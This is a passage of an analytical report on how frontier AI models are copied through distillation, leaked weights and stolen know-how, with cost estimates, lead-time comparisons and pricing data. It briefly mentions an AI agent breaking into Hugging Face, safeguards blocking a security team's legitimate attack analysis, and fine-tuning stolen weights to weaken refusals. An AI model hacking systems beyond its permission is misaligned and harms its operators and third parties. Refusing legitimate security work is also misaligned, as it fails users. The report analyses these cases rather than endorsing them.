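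The table has the same weakness. It compares the cloner's cost with the owner's, but the cloner's alternative is to build a similar model itself, at cost D. A follower's D is much lower than what the leader spent, because the follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and avoid ideas that have already failed, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough.

MiniMax's accounts allow a rough estimate of the saving on this basis. The company spent about $250 million a year on research computing and staff, including about $32 million on final runs. In its clearest case, Epoch AI estimated that copying could reduce the computing needed to a sixth at most. If MiniMax saved that much on final runs alone, it would have had to spend another $160 million without copying, and building from scratch would have cost 1.6 times as much. If it saved that much on all research computing,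 building from scratch would have cost about 4.7 times as much. A smaller saving would bring both multiples closer to 1.

These are averages over a whole model. The ratio could be much higher for a single skill, especially if the cloner has no means of its own to train it. Anthropic's complaint is about particular capabilities, which it says competitors can acquire "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently, though it hasn't published the fraction.

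### Buying answers instead of chips

US export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, so a Chinese developer may have more money than it can spend on computing. Interconnects describes buying answers from an API as one of the few other ways for such a company to use more computing, and as far easier than smuggling in and setting up tens of thousands of chips.

Producing the answers took a modest amount of computing. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 revenue on serving customers. If the same share applied to the campaigns, $10 million of answers would have used $6 million of computing, or 3 million chip-hours at $2 each. DeepSeek used slightly less than that for V3's final training run. But MiniMax could buy about 95 million chip-hours a year at the same price with its research budget, so the answers would add only 3% to that total.

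However, those chip-hours ran a model that the cloner didn't have. To produce answers of the same quality itself, the cloner would first have to train a comparable model. A run like the one in the GPT-4.5 example takes about 173 million chip-hours, or almost two years of MiniMax's research computing, not counting experiments. A cloner who buys answers gets some of the benefit of that run without needing the chips.

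Scarcity also changes what a chip-hour is worth. Suppose a company could pay an API $10 million for answers, or get equally useful ones by running an open model on its own chips for 3 million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 an hour, the open model would be cheaper, at $6 million. But if the company can't rent any more chips, it has to take those hours from other work. If each hour is worth $6 to that work, using its own chips costs $18 million, and the API is cheaper. With 5,000 chips, the job would also stop all other work on them for 25 days.

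Buying answers also carries less risk than buying chips. Almazora reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and must pay about 80% of that however little it uses. An API customer pays only for what it uses and can stop at any time. This advantage isn't limited to Chinese developers. Lambert recalls that the Olmo 3 team used millions of chip-hours on donated computers to generate training data because it had neither the chips nor the cash.

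A cloner still needs chips for reinforcement learning and for serving its own customers, so a developer with very few chips can't make full use of bought answers. This is one reason Lambert expects limits on chip sales to hold Chinese developers back far more than limits on distillation would.

The newsletter Interconnected argues that the real shortage is data. Its author visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026 and concluded that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they have no large business to supply them with data, while laboratories inside Alibaba, ByteDance or Xiaomi can draw on their parent companies' users. The alternative to distilling is to pay experts to produce the data, which American developers can order from specialist firms for millions of dollars. One Chinese team had tried local vendors and found the quality poor. On this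 view, if distillation stopped, Chinese vendors would eventually meet the demand, and the independent companies would suffer only a temporary setback. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, if correct, weakens part of this argument, because the largest known distillation campaign would then have come from a company with more data of its own than almost any other in China.

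## Case reports of leaked and stolen models

Training on a model's answers produces at best a close imitation, whereas a leaked weights file is the model itself. Two well-known leaks involved large language models, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both became public because somebody posted the files for anyone to download. A company or government that stole weights for its own use would keep quiet, and the owner might not notice or might choose not to disclose the theft. These cases therefore show what hobbyists and researchers do with a free exact copy, but not how often thieves take weights or what a rival developer would do with them.

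### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. It approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop, and gave them the model's weights. LLaMA came in four versions, with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that LLaMA outperformed OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison.

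A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. By the next day, a user was running the smallest version on their own machine, using about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. Others put the files on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta filed takedown requests with those sites, but the torrents kept spreading.

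Modified versions followed within days. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the memory needed for the smallest version to about 4 gigabytes. Alpaca, released on 13 March, didn't depend on the leak, because its developers were university researchers, the group Meta had intended the weights for. But they published their training data and method, so anyone with the leaked files could repeat the fine-tuning for about $100. Another project, Alpaca-LoRA, soon reduced the job to a few hours on a single consumer graphics card.

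It is harder to establish whether the leak did any harm. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". This forecast would be difficult to check, because a spam message seldom shows which model produced it, and a spammer without LLaMA could have used another model.

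Meta was not selling LLaMA, so the leak could not reduce its sales. Meta defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and did not deny the leak, according to a Vice report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, with a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Tools that people had written for the first LLaMA, including llama.cpp, soon worked with the second. This resembles the network effect in Conner and Rumelt's piracy model, in which people who use a product without paying make it more valuable to everyone else. It is unclear how much of this benefit Meta owes to the leak, because approved researchers were also building on LLaMA.

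### Miqu

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-1-70B, and enthusiasts ran quick, informal tests on it. According to The Decoder, it equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best downloadable model, on most of the tests. On some it also beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold through its API. These results started speculation about where the model had come from.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked file was quantised, so it stored the weights less precisely to let the model run on cheaper computers. The leak was therefore an exact copy of the customer's file but only an approximate copy of the model Mistral had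 trained. The file also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner identify its model or trace a leak.

The model finished its general training in September 2023, on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B. It was about four months old when it leaked, and people could still use it in place of a product Mistral charged for. Mistral responded by moving on. Mensch ended the post by promising more progress, and on 26 February the company released a stronger model, Mistral Large.

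Mistral made no visible effort to suppress the copy. Mensch commented on the download page that the uploader "might consider attribution". In *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion about whether to remove the model, one user wrote that Mistral "seems to not care", though this was only an impression. Mistral may have judged that a takedown would achieve nothing once the file had spread, or that attention from programmers was worth more than a few lost sales of an old model.

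Users again quickly made altered versions. They first converted the file back into a format suitable for training, which didn't restore the lost precision. In February they published fine-tuned models such as Senku-70B, as well as miqu-1-120b, a larger network made by repeating layers of the original. These projects cost little because the expensive training had already been done. None of the models had a licence from Mistral, so a business that built a product on one would have taken a legal risk.

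### What the weights leave out

In both cases, people with the leaked files could run the model almost immediately because they already knew its architecture. Meta had published LLaMA's architecture, and Miqu used the same one as Llama 2, for which good free software existed. With a closed model, a thief would also have to steal or reconstruct the architecture and the software that runs it efficiently. An exact copy of a leading model would therefore probably be harder to use than these two leaks suggest.

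Hardware is another difference. A 7-billion-weight model fits on one good graphics card, but Toner puts a leading model's weights at several terabytes. Suppose the file is 3 terabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Just holding the model takes about 40 chips, and at $2 per chip-hour they cost

40 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $700,000 a year

At $25 per million output tokens, the same money would buy 28 billion tokens from the owner. A thief who needs fewer than that would save money by paying for the API, even if the break-in cost nothing, so stealing such a model to avoid fees makes sense only for a very heavy user. It makes more sense for someone the owner refuses to serve, or who wants to use the model in ways the owner forbids.

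A thief who wants to sell the model as a service needs far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers in 2025, and stolen weights would not have reduced a competitor's bill for serving the same traffic. Paying customers also want support and reliable service. Large companies are unlikely to buy from a seller that can't explain where its model came from, and the owner can take legal action against any that do. The seller can still look for customers in countries where the owner doesn't operate, if it can get enough chips there.

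The Miqu leak gave holders of the file a model that reflected what Mistral could do in September 2023, but not the staff, data and methods that had produced it, which Mistral still had. The holders could improve the model by fine-tuning it, but to keep up with Mistral over several generations, they would have had to develop new models themselves or wait for another leak.

### What possession allows

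The main advantage of holding a model's weights is that the owner can't take them back or see how they are used. An unauthorised group that reportedly used an Anthropic model in 2026 lacked this advantage. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about 40 companies so that they could improve their security before a wider release. According to Fortune (2026), press reports in April said that the group had been using the model continuously since its release, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group did not have the weights, so its requests still ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, and Anthropic could look for them and cut them off. Someone with a private copy has no account to lose and can run as many queries as the hardware allows.

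Further training is the other large benefit. Someone who has the weights can adapt the model to a new language or task, or compress it to run more cheaply, while a customer who fine-tunes it through an API can do only what the owner permits and can't take the result elsewhere. Updating every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, but Alpaca-LoRA avoided most of the extra memory use by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

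The holder can also remove restrictions. An owner usually restricts a model by training it to refuse certain requests and by running separate software that filters questions and answers. The filters stay on the owner's computers, so they don't affect a stolen copy. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training can weaken them. LLaMA offers little evidence of this because the leaked versions were base models with hardly any training to refuse. Some Miqu derivatives, such as MiquMaid, were role-playing models whose makers wanted fewer refusals. These users valued a modified copy more than an exact one, even though it was probably no better at reasoning or programming.

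### Stealing know-how instead of a model

A thief can also take the knowledge needed to build models. Toner divides this knowledge into methods, data and hardware designs, and gives a recent example of the theft of each. In 2023 an intruder read internal messages at OpenAI and took details of how it develops its technology. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers. The hardware example is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, whose trial produced an unusually detailed record of what a thief did after the theft.

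Methods are much easier to take than weights. Toner observes that a valuable method may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers who change jobs legally take many methods with them. But a method only reduces the cost of building a model. In 2024 final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, and much of the rest went on experiments. A rival that knew exactly how to build one model could in principle skip up to nine tenths of that computing, but would still have to pay for the final run. If it had the weights instead, it could skip all of the computing but might not know how to make the next model.

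Ding copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account between spring 2022 and spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets in the case concerned Google's AI chips, the network that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Prosecutors' experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to develop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

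Ding got very little from the files he took from Google. According to The Wire China, he and a business partner tried in April 2023 to raise $5–8 million for a system to manage large groups of chips. Three well-known investors met them, but none invested. One wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation. Ding then founded a company, Zhisuan, and joined MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme whose standard investment was $300,000 for 7% of the company. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer. Ding was advertising a system on the scale of 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $300,000 would rent that many chips for 15 hours.

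The judge found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting the company off the ground, according to a summary of the defence's arguments in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The documents may still have been valuable. The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, about three months after Zhisuan's incorporation, and a large company with its own chip designers might have made much better use of them. But even such a company might have struggled to apply some of what they contained. A recruiter had earlier told Ding that one Chinese employer worried that Google's systems were so specialised and interconnected that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. Mansfield attributed many of the most expensive imitations to this kind of know-how, which is most useful alongside everything else the innovator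 has.

The case also provides figures for estimating the penalty that someone copying a model can expect. Google took about 19 months to discover the main theft. Its investigators questioned Ding in early December 2023 about 66 uploaded files, accepted a signed statement that Ding had deleted any confidential material, and closed their inquiry. They found the other stolen files only after a tip three weeks later about Ding's activities in Beijing.

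A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, writing that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding's sentence was one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years. Restitution compensates a victim for losses, so the $190,000 does not measure what the secrets might have saved a competitor.

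Both sides have appealed. On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, its backer MiraclePlus and three related entities, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus invests in many start-ups, so the sanctions could easily cost it more than its stake in Zhisuan was ever worth. Investors who expect such sanctions have a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from, which makes stolen know-how harder to finance.

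### How much protection is worth buying

An attacker's budget determines how much protection an owner needs. According to Toner's Senate testimony, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, found many improvements that leading companies could make immediately, but concluded that resisting more sophisticated attackers would take large investments over a longer period. Part of the reason is that a thief will try if the weights are worth more than the cost of the break-in plus the expected penalty. Suppose they are worth 100 to a criminal gang and 1,000 to a foreign government. Security that raises the cost of a break-in to 150 would stop the gang but not the government, which may also have little to fear from a court.

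The owner may not find it worthwhile to spend more on security. If a theft would cost the owner 200, and better security would reduce the chance of one from 30% to 10%, that security is worth 40 on average, and the owner won't pay more than that. But a government that stole the weights might also harm people who have no dealings with the owner. Because the owner doesn't count their losses, there is an economic argument for public funding or regulation where the likely thief is a state.

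Defences against intruders might have stopped the thefts from OpenAI and Mercor, but they would not have prevented the other three cases. Miqu came from a customer's employee, Ding was an employee, and LLaMA leaked after Meta had sent the weights to outsiders. If each of n people with access has a probability p of leaking the files in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person with access to a model file independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with 40 people and 63% with 1,000. An owner can reduce this risk at little expense by giving the file to fewer people, but it then loses some of the benefits of sharing. Meta wanted researchers to study LLaMA, and Mistral wanted early customers.

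## Market evidence: prices, lead time and the owner's position

An owner loses money when a copy takes its customers, forces it to cut prices or shortens its lead. Nobody publishes these losses, but outsiders can observe how quickly rival models catch up, what they cost and roughly who uses them. Most of the figures concern open-weight models, which anyone can download, or Chinese models, and many models are both. Neither group consists only of copies, so the figures set an upper limit on the damage from copying but don't measure it.

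### How long the lead lasts

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a combined index of tests, and counted the days between them. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

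The 93 days include 29 that passed after Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days. Moonshot had been selling the model through its API since 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so an API customer could buy that performance from a rival after only 52 days. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better follower appears. If a follower releases a model every T days, each of them L days behind at launch, its average lag is

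L + T/2

With L at 64 and T at 180, that comes to 154 days, so an owner's lead on an ordinary day is longer than the lag at a rival's launch.

Launch lags show no steady trend. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. *Are open models catching up* counts DeepSeek-V3 as matching GPT-4o after seven months, although V3 scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis' scale and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Raschka's rule would not count that as a match.

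Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index by fitting an S-shaped curve to models' results on each test. Epoch AI uses logistic curves, which have roughly the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − d)))

where E is the model's general ability, d is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the curves together gives every model a value of E, even if two models took different tests. On this index the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, as Epoch AI reported in May. The estimate from October 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, was about three months. Individual scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 had 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166.

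Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI. The average includes a time when Chinese developers were much further behind. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, estimated the gap by eye from one of Epoch's charts. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

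Converting a gap in points into a gap in time requires knowing how fast the leaders are improving. An 8-point gap is four months of progress at two points a month, or eight months at one. Percentages are harder to interpret. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes a statement in Stanford University's AI Index that the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March. Kimi K3 was only 3% behind Fable 5 on Epoch's index, but that is five points, or two and a half months of progress at two points a month.

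Estimates for hacking ability differ again. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that tracks how well models can write software exploits. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading models had reached 171. Epoch counted the months up to October, at least a month after GLM-5.3 came out. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

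*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares release dates instead. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. The American testing centre CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, but that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI therefore found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, whereas Epoch found a longer one.

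Such disagreements arise partly because some tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, deliberately or by accident. Distillation may widen this difference, because student models do best on tasks that resemble their training examples. For a buyer whose work looks nothing like a public test, the owner's lead may therefore be longer than most of these estimates.

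| Estimate | Followers | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | best open-weight model | general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | best American open-weight model | general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | best open-weight models | general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | best Chinese models | general ability | 7 months |
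| Barry, October 2026 | best open-weight model | hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, at its release | hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open-weight models | private tests | 8–10 months |

All of these estimates count from the date a closed model becomes public. That is the right date for studying sales and copying, because outsiders cannot buy or query a model before then, but the owner may have had it for months.

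### Prices per token and per task

Rival models usually have lower list prices, but the companies with the leading closed models have been cutting theirs. The July prices below come from Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, and the October prices come from Willison.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
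|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July | $3 | $15 |
| OpenAI's Sol | July | $5 | $30 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | October | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | $4 | $20 |

In three months OpenAI cut the output price of its Sol line by two thirds, to exactly what Moonshot charged. The cut resembles the price war in the earlier pricing example, where the owner matches a rival's price, but it may have other causes. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic and Google, newer chips make tokens cheaper to produce, and the later Sol may be a smaller model. The cut would be a loss caused by copying only if Moonshot could not have offered a comparable model without copying.

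Prices per task can give a different ranking. Kimi K3 had no clear advantage once its heavy use of tokens was counted, but its successor, K3.1 Pro, did better. In *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, 송 (2026) reports that a task cost $2.11 with K3.1 Pro and 2.8 times as much with Opus 5.5. Since K3.1 Pro's tokens cost half as much as Opus's, it must also have used fewer tokens, or more of the discounted kind, even though the article describes its answers as long. It was slower than Opus and scored 55 on a general index, compared with 58 for Opus.

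AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, a 45-fold difference. These figures use advertised prices and compare the open models with older closed models, not the ones the owners were selling by July. They also exclude every task that only the closed model could solve reliably, and customers have most reason to pay the owner's price for those tasks.

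### Who uses the cheaper models

Usage figures depend heavily on which users the source covers. OpenRouter gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account. In *State of AI* (2025), OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens over a year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers for *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* and put these models at about 1% of API use.

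Both sources could be right about the people they cover. OpenRouter attracts programmers who like to switch between models, and Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Menlo surveyed American companies, which have more reason than others to avoid Chinese suppliers, and it is a major investor in Anthropic. Neither source covers much of the use inside China or of downloaded models that people run themselves.

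A share of tokens also overstates a share of revenue when the tokens are cheap. If Chinese models supply 30% of the tokens at a tenth of the average price of the rest, their share of spending is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

Usage can understate demand when a provider lacks capacity. Thompson relays a report that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because it couldn't keep up with demand. An owner may keep some customers only because its rivals are short of chips. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to gain API share mainly in repetitive automated work. In that kind of work, a buyer can check that a cheaper model is good enough and then run it many times.

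### The cost that copying can't avoid

Thompson's main argument is that people confuse two kinds of cost when they discuss cheap models. The cost of developing a model is fixed, while the cost of serving it grows with sales. If producing a dollar's worth of answers takes 50 cents of computing, sales of $100,000 cost $50,000 to serve and sales of $100 million cost $50 million. Someone who downloads, steals or distils a model avoids some or all of the development cost, but still has to pay to produce every answer.

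Thompson adds that once several models can do the same job, customers will pay about the same for any of them, and profits will depend on serving costs. In Thompson's example, three suppliers can each produce 10 units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If customers want 25 units at $20, the price settles at $20. The first supplier then makes a profit of $10 a unit, the second $5 and the third nothing. Copying a model may get a company into this market, but it doesn't make the company the cheapest supplier. The company's serving costs depend on how much memory the model takes up, how fully the company uses its chips and how many tokens the model needs to finish a job.

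On this view, the owners are in a strong position because they have served each level of quality for months before anyone else and can use their best models to make serving cheaper. Thompson doubts that Chinese models cost less to run. In this account, Chinese models look cheap because a shortage of computing lets OpenAI and Anthropic charge far more than they could if supply met demand.

Thompson gives no cost data for this, and Epoch AI's figures suggest a limit to how far Anthropic could have cut its prices. By those figures, the company spent about 60% of its 2025 revenue on serving customers. If it had halved its prices that year with the same customers and costs, it would have earned about $50 for every $60 it spent on serving them. Costs per token have probably fallen since, and a low price may bring in more customers, but an owner can't match every discount straight away.

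Open-weight models allow a better test of whether a low price reflects a low cost of serving. Several companies can host the same weights, so competition should push their prices close to that cost. If American hosts can keep charging a third of the owner's price for the same finished work, the cheaper model is cheap to run. If only its developer can offer that price, the developer may be selling at a loss to win customers.

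### The share-price fall of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17%, cutting the company's market value by about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. Shares in Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, fell 17%, and those in the electricity producer Vistra fell 28%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%, while Apple and Meta rose.

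Economists use an event study to estimate how much of such a move is due to a particular piece of news. They subtract the return they would have expected from the market's movement that day:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rm)

R is the share's return, Rm is the market's, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. If α is about zero and Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the index, its expected fall was 3% and its abnormal fall 14%. The 14% figure is too low, because Nvidia made up about 7% of the index and caused most of the index's fall. The rest of the index fell by about a third of a percent, which puts Nvidia's abnormal fall above 16%.

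Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% the next day, recovering 44% of the loss, and by 20 February they had regained about 90% of it. The recovery doesn't prove that investors had overreacted, since other news arrived in those weeks, including large spending plans from Nvidia's customers.

The timing of the episode makes it weak evidence about copying. OpenAI publicly alleged that DeepSeek had distilled its models on 29 January, two days after the fall. Nvidia's shares dropped another 4% that day, but there were also reports that the US government might tighten limits on its sales to China. The date of the first fall is odd too, because R1 had been out for a week and DeepSeek had published its $5.6 million training figure a month earlier. The main change over the weekend was that DeepSeek got more attention, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

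The fall in share prices is a much better measure of investors' fear of cheap training than of their fear of cloning. The companies that fell furthest did not own the copied models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. Nvidia's value depends on how many chips developers will buy, and R1 was a sign that they might need fewer. If investors had believed that R1 depended on copying an expensive American model, the news would have been less alarming for Nvidia, because somebody would still have needed the chips to build the original.

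### What owners tell investors

Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares provides figures that were missing in January 2025. Almazora reports that the filing shows a twelvefold increase in revenue, so the copying that Anthropic complains of has not prevented fast growth. But revenue alone can't show whether the company could have grown faster or charged more without the copying.

A warning about distillation in a company's prospectus is weak evidence that distillation has cost the company anything. Investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers include many risks that may never matter. The company's estimate of the harm may also be too low in a prospectus and too high in a letter to the Senate, because it wants investors to believe that its lead is safe and legislators to believe that the lead needs protection. Better evidence would be a number that auditors could check,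 such as revenue lost when customers left for a named rival, or a price cut with the reason recorded when managers made it.

Thompson offers another explanation for the owners' alarm. When training used more computing than serving, a developer needed high prices to pay for its next model, so any cheap rival threatened its plans. As serving grows faster than training, an owner can earn that money from larger sales at lower prices. If so, part of the alarm reflects an old business plan, and owners could withstand cheaper competitors better than their statements suggest.

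### What owners give up to protect the lead

Owners have responded by hiding their models' reasoning, refusing to serve some regions, checking customers' identities and holding back their strongest models. Each measure turns away some honest buyers or makes the service worse for them.

Refusing to serve certain regions is the restriction with the clearest cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Suppose the loss was $300 million a year and 40% of revenue is left after serving costs. The lost profit would then be $120 million a year. Epoch's figures imply that Anthropic's total revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion, which at the same margin left $150 million a month. If a close copy would have wiped out all of that profit, the restriction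 had to delay the copy by less than a month to pay for itself. If the copy would have taken only a tenth of the profit, the delay had to be eight months.

Given Thompson's account of the market, the real cost is probably lower, because an owner with too few chips to serve everyone can use the chips it would have used for Chinese customers to serve others. Restrictions will cost more once the shortage ends. Their benefit is also uncertain, because a developer that can't buy access openly may still get it from a reseller.

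Identity checks are cheaper. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued document before they can use some of its models through the API. This takes an honest company a few minutes, but someone who runs thousands of false accounts needs thousands of documents. OpenAI may lose a few customers who value their privacy. Hiding a model's reasoning takes the owner little computing, though customers lose a way to check answers, and the experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on how much it hinders a determined cloner.

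Holding back a model is the most drastic measure, because the owner loses most of its sales while the restriction lasts. If a copy always arrives four months after public release, delaying the release by two months also delays the copy by two months. The owner still gets four months of sales without a copy, but independent rivals have two more months to catch up. A delay makes commercial sense only if the owner can use the model profitably in private, for example in its own research or with a few high-paying customers.

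Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for security reasons, but what followed is also evidence about copying. In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar hacking ability had arrived, naming GLM-5.3. Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 5 points below Mythos Preview, so "similar" may overstate the match. Still, within about five months Z.ai had come close to a model that very few outsiders could query. Z.ai may have learned from other closed models, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold openly, was nearly as strong as Mythos Preview. An owner that holds back its best model gains little if a competitor sells one almost as good.

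Restrictions can also send customers to the rivals that owners fear. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, its security team tried to use American models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the work, according to a report that Thompson quotes, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* later noted that OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models' strongest hacking abilities only through special access programmes. Such programmes can keep trusted customers from leaving if approval comes quickly enough to be useful in an emergency.

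### Why followers stay close

Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a cycle of distilling each new American model and then releasing a Chinese one explains such a regular lag better than independent innovation does.

But a steady lag can arise without any copying. Suppose a model's ability depends on effective computing, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If the leader has k times as much as the follower, and both multiply theirs by G every year, the follower's lag in years is

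log k / log G

With k and G both equal to 10, the lag stays at one year. If the follower learns to use its computing three times as efficiently, k falls to 3.3 and the lag to about six months. The lag would be the same whether that saving came from distillation, published research or the follower's own engineering. Epoch AI likewise suspects that the gap in ability between American and Chinese developers has stayed fairly constant because the gap in computing has.

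Developers can also imitate a model from ideas alone within a few months. Epoch recalls that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information. The team had no API to distil from. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months, in some cases with several times less computing. Researchers also spread methods when they change employers, though they move in both directions.

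Chinese developers also have their own reasons to be efficient. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan described storing weights with fewer bits and distillation as two of their responses to the chip shortage. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's improvement mainly to changes in the model's architecture, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Moonshot would probably say this whether or not it had copied, and a company can both change its model's architecture and copy another model.

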